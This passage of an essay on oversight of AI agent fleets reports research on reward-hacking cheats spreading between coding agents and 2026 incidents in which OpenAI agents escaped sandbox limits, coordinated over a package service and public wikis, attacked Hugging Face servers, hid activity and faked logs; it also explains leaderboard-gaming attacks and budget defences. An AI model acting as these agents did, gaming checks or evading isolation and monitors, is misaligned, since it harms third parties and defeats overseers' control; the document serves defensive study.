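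Agents could carry cheating over to a new problem. Some agents saw an accepted cheat, then started a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation. On the new problem, 70 percent of them cheated, compared with 32 percent of agents whose record had been empty from the start. Most of this effect disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In that case, 39 percent cheated, compared with 32 percent.

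Vaid tested how far cheating could spread from one agent by building 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors, with no labels. Every network contained one planted agent that always cheated and 64 planted honest agents, leaving 191 free to choose whether to cheat. On the first of two problems, with the honest agents silent, the share of these 191 that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later, or about 57 agents per network. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

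Some of this cheating may not have been copying. In a separate experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, without having seen anyone cheat. Every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The rates therefore measure how often agents cheat after seeing a cheat, and are weak evidence of how often a working fleet would produce one.

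### Passing a cheat through code, memory and plans

Vaid's agents were ordinary released models. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) started instead with agents that had learned to cheat in training. The researchers exposed small open models to documents about how the test software works, then rewarded them for passing tests they could cheat on. The models learned to interfere with the testing instead of solving the problems. Two of them then worked alongside 14 models without this training.

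Hu and colleagues counted a submission as a cheat only if it contained a known trick, passed the weak tests and failed a stricter check. The cheat could reach another agent in three ways. In the code condition, the receiving agent saw up to ten of the cheater's passing programs, all from other tasks, so it could learn the trick but not copy an answer. In the memory condition, both agents added their work and test results to a shared store over 12 rounds. In the planning condition, the cheater wrote a plan in plain language for another agent to carry out, and revised it after each failure.

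The table gives the percentage of cheats for some of the receiving models when the cheating agent was based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. The code column covers ten examples.

| Receiving model | Code | Shared memory | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9 | 28.7 | 10.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5 | 14.0 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9 | 16.0 | 24.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4 | 11.1 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | not tested |
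| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 37.2 |

The planning figures count problems on which the agent cheated at least once in up to 16 attempts, while the other columns count single submissions, so the columns are not directly comparable. Still, neither model in the last two rows ever adopted the trick from code or memory, but both often followed a plan that described it, so a test of one channel can miss a weakness in another.

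GPT-5.5 showed a similar gap. It almost never cheated on its first attempt after seeing the code. But when that attempt failed and it received the test output, it then cheated on 25 percent of those problems, again with ten examples in view.

Hu and colleagues also ran chains of six agents, in which each agent saw only the previous agent's passing work. The original cheater took part only at the start, but on hard problems the cheats persisted in several chains. In a chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, they became more common, and the comments justifying them became more frequent and more persuasive. Although no agent had been asked to make the exploit spread more easily, 87 percent of Qwen3-235B's submissions were cheats when it was given the sixth agent's code, compared with 16 percent when it was given the original cheater's code.

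### When a cheat spreads and when it dies out

Whether a rare cheat spreads depends on how readily agents adopt it and how much honest work competes with it. Hu and colleagues express this with a propagation factor, which works like the reproduction number of a disease. Suppose each agent looks at k shared submissions before writing its own. Let θ₁ be the probability that the agent cheats if exactly one of the k submissions is a cheat, and u₀ the probability that it passes without cheating if none of them is.

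If a small fraction x of the shared work consists of cheats, the chance that an agent sees one is about kx. The agent then passes by cheating with probability of about kxθ₁, and passes honestly with probability of about u₀. Only passing work goes on to the next agent, so the new fraction of cheats is

$$x_{\text{next}}\approx\frac{k\theta_1}{u_0}\,x=R\,x,\qquad R=\frac{k\theta_1}{u_0}.$$

A rare cheat spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. Suppose k = 5 and θ₁ = 0.1 on both hard and easier tasks, so that an agent shown one cheat among five examples cheats 10 percent of the time. On hard tasks, where agents pass honestly 40 percent of the time, R = 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. On easier tasks, where they pass honestly 80 percent of the time, R = 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. If cheats start as 1 percent of the shared work, after five steps they make up about 3 percent on the hard tasks and 0.1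 percent on the easier ones.

A checker that rejects most honest proposals is therefore a good place for an exploit to spread. This may help explain why Vaid's rates are so high. No honest program could pass the faulty test, so there was no honest passing work to compete with the cheats. (The formula does not apply exactly, because Vaid's record also showed work that had failed.)

The estimates for real models fit the theory reasonably well. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, Hu and colleagues measured an R of 3.40 (95 percent confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the cheats came with comments justifying them. Without such comments, R was below 1. It was also below 1 for the same model on the full set of problems, where the cheats died out.

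For the hard problems, the researchers then added known correct solutions to the pool of candidates. The formula predicted that cheating would start to decline once these solutions made up about 53 percent of the pool. With none added, cheating grew. At 36 percent it persisted, and at 53 and 69 percent it declined.

The formula assumes that agents sample the shared work at random, that their responses stay the same from step to step and that no agent cheats without first seeing a cheat. It also applies only while cheats are rare. Once they are common, they may still spread even if R is below 1, because an agent that sees three or four cheats may be far easier to persuade than one that sees a single example. If agents sometimes cheat unprompted, as Vaid's did, new cheats keep appearing even when R is low.

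### Warnings and code review

Honest agents can slow the spread of cheating by warning the others. In one of Vaid's experiments, 54 of 84 agents cheated after seeing an unlabeled cheat. When an honest teammate also posted a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule, 18 of 84 did. In another experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 after one warning and to 2 after two. In the large networks, cheating reached 12 percent after three rounds with warnings, compared with 30 percent without them.

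The effect of a warning depends heavily on its timing and placement. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20 percent when the same warning accompanied an unlabeled cheat. A note that an honest agent left in the record, above its own code, made almost no difference. Warnings in a fleet would therefore have to reach the other instances before the checker's approval does, which is difficult if approval takes seconds.

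Code review can stop a cheat before other instances see it. If a reviewer accepts a fraction a_H of cheats and a fraction a_N of other passing work, the propagation factor changes from R to R × a_H/a_N. When R is 1.25, the reviewer only has to accept cheats less than 80 percent as often as other work to bring the factor below 1. When R is 3.40, that threshold is 29 percent. A reviewer that accepted 10 percent of cheats and 90 percent of other work would reduce the factor from 3.40 to 0.38.

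Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of review on agents following a cheater's plans. Asking each agent to inspect its own code reduced cheating in every model tested, though most models still cheated sometimes. Using a separate agent as the reviewer worked better. Every reviewer reduced the number of cheats that got through, and several let through almost none, but even these rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers also accepted more cheats when told that the code had passed its tests, so some of the tests' errors carried over into the review.

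Vaid's results suggest that rejecting a cheat does not stop cheating from spreading if other agents can still see it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code remained in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw it cheated. In Hu and colleagues' formula, by contrast, rejected work never reaches the next agent. Vaid suggests removing rejected cheats from the record to test whether the spread stops. For a fleet with a shared store of results, quarantining failed exploits is probably safer, even though engineers have good reasons to keep records of failed attempts.

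### Evidence that the spread is limited

Some agents never copy the cheats they see. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 of Vaid's trials and reported the faulty test every time. In Hu and colleagues' code condition, half of the 14 receiving models cheated in fewer than 1 percent of their submissions, even with ten examples. Some of those models may have lacked the skill to use the trick, but that can't explain why Claude Opus 5.5 didn't cheat, since it correctly identified the fault.

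Such resistance does not seem to depend on which company developed the model. In Hu and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.7 was among the most easily influenced models and GPT-5.5 was among the least. But in Vaid's experiments, an accepted cheat raised cheating in every OpenAI model. Results from one model on one set of tasks are a poor guide to other models and tasks.

Whether cheating spreads also depends on the problem. On the second problem in Vaid's large networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated, although each network again had a planted cheater. An average over many problems could hide an exploit that spreads widely on a few and not at all on the others.

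*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas designed to make agents pass them on. Some spread through small teams of coding agents, but harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones, and most frontier models were less susceptible. A brief warning in an agent's standing instructions made the agent almost immune. The warning was in place before the idea arrived, which agrees with Vaid's finding that early warnings work best. The researchers consider the risk real but currently limited.

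There is also reason to doubt that teams search better at all. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic. Both used the same 7-billion-parameter model and had the same number of model calls for improving their prompts. On 134 text-based household tasks, the team succeeded 76.9 percent of the time and the single agent 75.4 percent. The difference was not statistically significant, and the team used 1.8 times as many calls per task.

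This is good evidence that dividing one job among several roles does not necessarily make a small model more capable. It is less relevant to a fleet whose members search separately and share what they find. The planner and critic in this study gave the executor almost nothing to use, whereas an instance that receives a working exploit gets the result of a search too large for its own budget.

### Why a per-instance limit misses a received exploit

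A limit on candidates restricts how much each instance can search, but an instance that receives an exploit from another hardly needs to search. In the earlier example, with a one-in-a-million exploit and a limit of 16 candidates, an instance working alone almost never finds the exploit. An instance that has read about it can propose it as its first candidate. Finding the exploit took about a million candidates, but that search is visible only in the fleet's total because it was spread over some 62,500 instances that all stayed within their limits.

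*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes coming up with an unsafe strategy from adopting one. The agents in the study took harmful actions on at most 5 percent of normal tasks, but on 40 to 95 percent after inheriting an unsafe work history.

A limit on divergence might catch the received exploit, depending on the trusted distribution. Vaid's agents cheated 4 percent of the time after seeing honest work and 94 percent of the time after seeing one accepted cheat in a shared record. If the trusted distribution is their behavior after honest work, the divergence is at least 2.8 nats. That is more than a 0.1-quantilizer's maximum of 2.3 nats and about the same as the bound for choosing the best of 44 candidates.

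But if the trusted distribution is the same model reading the same record, the divergence is zero. The model would have cheated 94 percent of the time anyway, and so would a quantilizer with q = 1, which only imitates. The silent teachers in Cohen and colleagues' experiment benefited from the same loophole. Comparing each instance with a trusted distribution that has not seen the message would close the loophole. But adopting a teammate's correct solution would then also count against the budget, because it makes an otherwise rare action likely in the same way.

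## Have separately limited agents done this outside an experiment?

At least twice in 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had set to work separately found ways to communicate and pooled what they learned. In July, about 1,200 agents did so in an internal test, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In an episode that began in May, agents traded test answers on a public wiki. No researcher had planted a cheat for the agents to copy.

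### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can break into software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a secret string called a flag. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks cannot be solved using the specified flaw. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

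Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel, with some of its usual safeguards turned off to measure the models' full capabilities. Each agent had its own reasoning budget, sometimes large enough to last for days, and worked in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. But the sandboxes shared a service for installing software packages. On July 8, an agent with an impossible task used it to leave a request for help where other agents could read it.

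Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behavior, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. About 95 percent of the agents ran an internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. By the end of July 13, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

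Within four hours, the agents had a way to cheat on every task by working out its flag without breaking into anything, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). But they had read the benchmark's public paper and expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. So they spent days looking for a way to make the scorer pass tasks that nobody could solve as intended.

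The agents turned to Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. An automated review of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, though the investigators did not check these labels carefully. OpenAI's version of the scorer never examined how an agent got its flag. The agents could have passed on the first day, and the attack gained them nothing.

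On July 10, an agent found Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. The next day, agents exploited previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's production servers. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours joined in. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran commands on 41 production workers and took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories.

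A few agents refused to take part, but the investigators found none that tried to alert a human. Another agent noted in its reasoning that the attack was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, credits the detection to an AI-assisted system that linked separate warning signs in the company's security records. At that point Hugging Face did not know whose agents were responsible. It later recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and its staff connected the two investigations the next day.

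### How the agents pooled their budgets

About ten hours after the main message board began, an agent arrived that had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger remaining budget. The founder sent it a file of research notes. The newcomer then coordinated hundreds of other agents and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Because the newcomer could continue the founder's research on its own budget, the founder's budget no longer limited how far that research could go.

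Coordinators sought out agents with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin the agents' own tasks. In some experiments, an agent left behind a program that would report on the scorer after the agent had submitted its answer and shut down. The agent could gain nothing from this, but one report revealed part of the command that ran the scorer.

Wijk and colleagues think an agent of similar ability working alone could not have reached some of these results, even in a very long run. They are less sure how much the cooperation helped overall. The agents never found a general way past the scorer they imagined, and they often duplicated or disrupted one another's work. Nobody ran the same agents without a message board, so the incident gives no speed-up figure like those from the bandit problem.

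OpenAI names four patterns of behavior that contributed: cheating for reward, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorized communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. Unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents with larger reasoning allowances were more likely to join the board.

OpenAI thinks the unauthorized communication came from training in which some agents had an approved tool for working together. In rare cases, agents without the tool improvised their own channel, and training then reinforced the behavior.

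Missing safeguards also contributed. OpenAI used automated monitors to read agents' reasoning in many training runs, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In a later test, giving the model the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products reduced its tendency to compromise infrastructure, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how often agents would do this in ordinary commercial use.

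### The wiki episode

DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to the technology site tbreak, OpenAI's agents first tried to edit a group of German-language wikis on May 11, succeeded on May 24 and became much more active in June. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages over six weeks, under 3,700 names the agents gave themselves. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports about 17,000 posts.

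The known limit on these agents was that they could read the web but were not supposed to post anything. They got around this by using quirks of old websites, then pooled their answers and shared ways to bypass restrictions and hide their activity.

Four outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, found the board and rebuilt its deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, covered their findings on September 4, the day they appeared. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed what it now calls the "wiki incident" and promised a framework for reporting such behavior. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the company had stayed quiet about it for weeks. The researchers' reconstruction was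 incomplete at first. Reuters soon reported at least 10 more sites, and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, raised the number to at least 12.

The cause is less certain than in the Hugging Face case. The researchers told Reuters that OpenAI had probably given the agents hard research questions while allowing them only to read the web. Ars Technica instead describes the work as probably a test of hacking ability, so the agents' task is also uncertain. When Reuters published its report, OpenAI had not publicly explained how or why its agents had used the sites.

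### How much two episodes can show

Both episodes involved OpenAI's agents and occurred within the same few months. They show that agents with separate limits can pool their work without any person telling them to, but not how often this happens. Episodes that broke something or left public traces were also more likely to be discovered. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of similar message boards among other companies' agents, which suggests that the problem isn't confined to OpenAI, but they give no numbers.

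The Hugging Face investigation is unusually detailed, but it had limits. OpenAI set its dates, agreed on its seven questions with the investigators, and removed some information before publication, including the exact sizes of the agents' budgets. The investigators could not run the research model themselves. They relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read millions of words of transcripts, and those agents made errors. The main events are well supported because OpenAI and Hugging Face reconstructed them separately, but the counts of motives and behaviors are less reliable.

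### What a total count would have shown

A global budget might have revealed the July effort sooner, depending on what it counted. Total computing time would probably have looked normal, because OpenAI had chosen how many agents to launch and how much each could use, and the agents gained by pooling those allowances. OpenAI's total would also have missed the work they ran on outside machines. A count of answers sent to the scorer would have been no better, because each agent shut down after submitting one.

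Activity in the shared package service was a much clearer sign. The 70,000 messages and files come to about 58 per agent over five days, which might not stand out in a single agent's record, but the total did. When OpenAI copied the part of the service that held the main board, on July 20, it contained about 20 million entries, of which about 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files. Most of the others seemed to come from further attempts to cheat on security tasks, and the investigators' first inspection suggested that less than 5 percent of them were ordinary use.

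The wiki shows the same contrast between individual and total activity. Agents posted 18,000 messages under 3,700 names, or about five per name, though one agent may have used several names. The total was about 900 times the number of edits the site had received in the previous decade.

OpenAI had in fact seen three warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face, including one caused by the sheer volume of activity. A fourth came after the attack:

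| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team observed message-board activity and forbidden internet access | Incident leaders did not learn how significant it was |
| June 27 | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity took the package service offline | OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the board, and resumed tests on July 7 |
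| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym runs |

An earlier count might therefore have become one more warning that nobody acted on. A global budget would have helped only if it stopped the agents automatically at the limit, no matter who kept the count. There was time for this to work, since about 65 hours passed between the first message on the main board and the first commands on Hugging Face's servers, and most of the activity came late in that period.

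The first cheat would have been much harder to prevent. Fewer than 80 agents had posted on the board when they found it, largely by reading public material about the benchmark. By then, they would have used almost none of a budget large enough for tens of thousands of agents.

### Which part was a failure of isolation

Most of the problems were failures of isolation and access control. An agent whose only task is to install software doesn't need to leave messages for other agents, and an agent that may only read the web doesn't need to edit a wiki. The right allowance for both actions was zero, which access controls can enforce without a ledger.

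OpenAI's remedies mostly follow this logic. The company is isolating sandboxes more strictly, cutting their routes to the internet, monitoring agents' reasoning during tests and training agents to stop safely when a task is impossible. If isolation had held in July, the agents would have searched separately. Some might still have cheated, but none could have passed a discovery or an unfinished project to another.

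A global budget would be more useful as a second barrier in case isolation fails, but both could fail together. By July 13, agents had administrator access to the package service, so they might have been able to alter a budget ledger kept there. The agents' transcripts were not fully reliable either. In at least 96 of them, agents had faked the recorded results of commands, though the cases investigators found were small tests.

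The budget would also have to cover more than one evaluation. On July 19, agents running a different model found access keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used them to regain administrator access. The earlier agents had already done most of the searching, so a budget that reset for each evaluation would have counted very little of it against the later agents. Clearing the service would not have removed everything either. OpenAI's rebuild of the service on July 6 removed the agents' message board, but the research model had been trained while agents were using it. Within days, that model's agents had built another board.

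## What should the budget count, and how large could it be?

In July 2026, OpenAI's total computing time would probably have looked normal while the traffic in its package service did not. Whether a global budget works therefore depends on what it counts. The main candidates are queries to the checker, divergence from trusted behavior, loss, and computing power. Ideally, the budget holder could observe the unit, add it up across instances and expect harm to rise with it. Each candidate falls short somewhere:

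| Unit | Can the budget holder observe it? | Does it add across instances? | Does it track harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to the checker | Yes, at the checker | Yes | Partly: more queries find more flaws, but a shared exploit needs only one |
| Divergence | Only with access to each instance's action probabilities | Yes, if the instances choose independently | Partly, within one search method |
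| Loss | Only afterward, and poorly for rare disasters | Expected loss does, if harms are separate | Yes, by definition |
| Computing power | Yes, for machines it can meter | Yes | Weakly |

Computation is the easiest quantity to meter because whoever runs the machines usually tracks it. But it is a poor guide to risk. Pooling the candidates from a thousand best-of-16 searches makes the winning action about a thousand times as likely to exploit a rare flaw, while adding hardly any computation. An instance that receives a finished exploit needs almost no computation to use it.

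A budget ultimately has to limit loss, but loss is hard to measure in time. Before an action, the checker can only predict the loss from its world model, so deducting predicted losses from the budget would not account for errors in that model. Actual losses can be recorded after each action, but rare disasters take a long time to show up. Three million decisions without a catastrophe would show only that the rate is probably below one in a million. Using worst-case loss would not require probabilities, but if every instance could conceivably cause a catastrophe, the first decision would use up the whole budget.

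Loss also has to be measured from a reference value. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses two: the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent, and the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, which is typically far worse. In the paper's examples, a catastrophic agent undoes benefits that earlier human activity built up.

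A fleet's effect should be measured against a world in which none of its instances run. Suppose the household assistants shift the electricity use of 2,500 homes into the cheap hour, when the power network can serve only 2,000. If any one assistant were switched off, the network would still fail with 2,499 homes, so measuring each assistant's effect separately would count zero for every one of them.

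That leaves queries, which affect how likely the fleet is to find a flaw, and divergence, which measures how strongly selection has influenced each decision. A ledger would probably need to record both.

### How repeated queries wear out a test

Statisticians have studied shared checks in machine-learning competitions. The host keeps a test set of n examples with secret answers, competitors submit answers, and a leaderboard shows the scores. A score estimates how accurate a submission would be on new examples, but some submissions score well by luck. Each scored submission is a query, and a score inflated by luck corresponds to an exploit.

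Suppose the competitors choose all k submissions before seeing any scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound on the chance that any score is wrong by more than ε:

$$\Pr(\text{some score is off by more than }\varepsilon)\;\le\;2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^{2}n}.$$

For a given level of confidence, the error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of k. With 4,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, a single score is within 2.1 percentage points of its true value, and a thousand scores are all within 3.6 points of theirs.

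Much larger errors are possible when a submission depends on earlier scores. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, describes an attack on a yes-or-no test by someone who knows nothing about the subject. The attacker submits k sets of random answers, and about half of them score slightly above 50 percent by chance. The attacker reverses every answer in the other sets, so that all k sets score slightly better than chance, and then submits the majority answer for each example. The combined answers' excess score grows roughly as √(k/n), though they are no better than chance on new examples.

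For 4,000 test examples, the bound and a normal approximation to the attack give these errors in percentage points:

| Scored submissions (k) | Largest error if all are chosen in advance (95% confidence) | Expected inflation from the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 15.5 |
| 10,000 | 4.0 | 39.6 |

Only the final submission in this attack depends on any scores, so a fleet could carry it out even if each instance were limited to one query. A thousand instances could each submit one set of random answers and send their scores to one more instance, which could combine them to inflate the fleet's final score by about 15 points.

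Replacing scores with pass or fail reveals less information but does not remove the problem. A thousand pass-or-fail answers have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations, and a cautious error bound has to cover every submission that could follow from them. For 4,000 examples, that bound is about 30 points. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there is also no computationally efficient method that can stay accurate on many more than n² adaptively chosen queries, where n is the number of examples. For 4,000 examples, that limit is on the order of 16 million queries, which a million instances trying 16 candidates each would reach in one round.

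### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes Thresholdout, a method that already includes something like a global budget. For each query, Thresholdout compares the average on a training set that analysts can see with the average on a holdout set that they cannot. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns very little about the holdout set. Otherwise it returns the holdout average with random noise added and subtracts one from a budget B. When B reaches zero, it stops answering.

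Thresholdout therefore charges only for surprises. To answer m queries to within τ, with a probability of failure of at most β, it is enough for the number of holdout examples to be of the order

$$n\approx\frac{B\,\log(m/\beta)}{\tau^{2}}.$$

A second bound grows only as about √B and is better for large budgets. In either case, the number of queries can grow exponentially with n.

The constants hidden in this formula are large. For a thousand queries, an error of 0.1, 95 percent confidence and a budget of ten surprises, the theorem requires about 17 million holdout examples. About 530 would be enough if the analyst chose all the queries in advance. Doubling the budget to 20 surprises doubles the 17 million, whereas allowing a million queries instead of a thousand raises it only to 28 million. The theorem is more useful for deciding what should count against a budget than for setting the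 budget's size.

Dwork and colleagues note that the proof works with any source of candidate answers in place of the training average. In a fleet, each instance could predict the checker's result, and the ledger could count only wrong predictions against the budget. Routine proposals would use none of the budget, while instances probing unfamiliar actions would soon exhaust it. But an instance that already had a working exploit would correctly predict that the exploit would pass, so using it would not reduce the budget either.

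### The Ladder and the problem of many accounts

Blum and Hardt's Ladder shows a competitor a new score only if it beats their previous best by some step η, and rounds it to a multiple of η. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a competitor can see at most about 1/η improvements. Everything the competitor has learned fits in a short list of when those improvements happened and how large they were. There are few enough possible lists that the bound for queries chosen in advance can cover all of them.

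The Ladder's error is at most of the order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions scored on n examples. With 4,000 examples and a step of 0.07, the proof implies an error of at most about 22 percentage points for a thousand submissions and 26 for a million, with 95 percent confidence. On an ordinary leaderboard, a million submissions would let the majority attack score almost 100 percent. When Blum and Hardt simulated an attack on 4,000 labels, the Ladder did much better than its worst case, and the remaining bias was no larger than chance would explain. But they used a version that sets its step size automatically, and Zheng later found a different attack that defeats that version.

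The Ladder's guarantee assumes that each competitor has one account. Zheng extended the guarantee to M accounts, with an error bound of the order (M log k / n)^(1/3). A thousand accounts therefore raise the bound tenfold, and keeping it the same would require a thousand times as many examples. If a competitor opens a new account for every submission, the Ladder gives no more protection than an ordinary leaderboard.

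An attacker with two accounts can defeat a leaderboard that shows exact ranks but no scores. The attacker submits random answers from one account, then changes a single answer and submits the result from the other. The ranks show which version is better. The attacker keeps that version and repeats the process for each answer until every answer is right.

A separate Ladder for each instance would have the same weakness as a per-instance limit. A single Ladder for the whole fleet would fix this by releasing a result only when it beats the best that any instance has achieved. Blum and Hardt suggest something similar for competitions where people might use several accounts, with one Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard instead of one for each team.

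All these guarantees keep a score close to what a much larger test of the same kind would give, but they cannot correct a test that measures the wrong thing. If a world model leaves out a hazard, more examples drawn from the same model will leave it out too, and an instance could exploit the omission on its first query.

### What happened to real test sets

Repeated submissions have inflated scores in actual competitions much less than the worst case allows. Blum and Hardt examined a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. The host had scored 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams on 3,600 public examples. The top 50 submissions did slightly worse on these than on 8,400 private examples, a difference within the range of chance. On a yes-or-no test with 3,600 examples, the majority attack would have added about 21 points with the same number of submissions.

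Studies from 2019 reached similar conclusions on a larger scale. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, which suggests that accuracy fell because the new images were harder, not because the models had overfitted the old ones. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues examined more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

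One explanation, from Mania and colleagues in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, is that models tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand models amount to far fewer than a thousand independent tries. Blum and Hardt suggest another explanation, which is that competitors who use the leaderboard only to see whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rules voluntarily.

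Copies of one AI system are probably even more alike than models from different teams, so counting their queries may overstate how much they search. But the 2019 results are weak evidence about a fleet of agents trying to get past the scorer, as OpenAI's agents did for days in July, because most people in those competitions were trying to build good models.

Even people can distort a leaderboard without a clever attack, by privately testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few companies had done this on Chatbot Arena, which ranks AI models by users' votes. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, the best score among them would still be about two standard errors too high on average. A count of published results would miss the other 26, so the ledger has to record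 every query at the checker.

### Overoptimization curves

The evidence on divergence comes from experiments that track true quality as the search gets stronger. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used one large reward model, a program that scores answers, as a substitute for human judgment. They trained smaller "proxy" models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimized language models against the proxies. If d is the square root of the divergence, the true score followed

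$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where RL stands for reinforcement learning, and α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, or about 10 nats.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, where the divergence is four times as high. Reaching that divergence takes far more than four times as many candidates. If the peak were at 2.5 nats, or about 32 candidates, the search would become worse than no search only beyond 10 nats, or about 60,000 candidates.

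The same number of nats of divergence means different things for different methods. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n to reach both the peak and the decline. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using divergence to compare methods. A system can use up divergence on changes in behavior that have nothing to do with the score, and a small, well-aimed change can matter a great deal while using very little. A fleet that mixed methods would need a separate conversion factor for each.

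The curves for the two methods were more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted true score against proxy score. A ledger could therefore count how far a proposal's score exceeds the usual level, which the checker can measure without knowing the instance's action probabilities. This measure is approximate, because reinforcement learning still reached a higher peak true score.

Model size had little effect on the turning point. Language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, although the larger one needs roughly five times as much computation per candidate. This is further evidence against budgeting by computing power. The result is also reassuring about more capable systems, but it covers only two sizes of an old model, and the results in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* are evidence to the contrary.

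A better-trained proxy can withstand more search. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the divergence budget K should depend on M, the number of human comparisons used to train the proxy. In their model, true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all possible answers is relevant to any given prompt. The average gain in true reward is then at most

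$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Once K exceeds the logarithm, more divergence cannot raise this limit. The useful budget therefore grows by only about 2.3 nats for ten times as much data.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted relationship between peak reward and the amount of data, using proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, their formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak reward. A plain logarithm explained 99.0 percent, so the evidence that peak reward grows slowly with data is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula.

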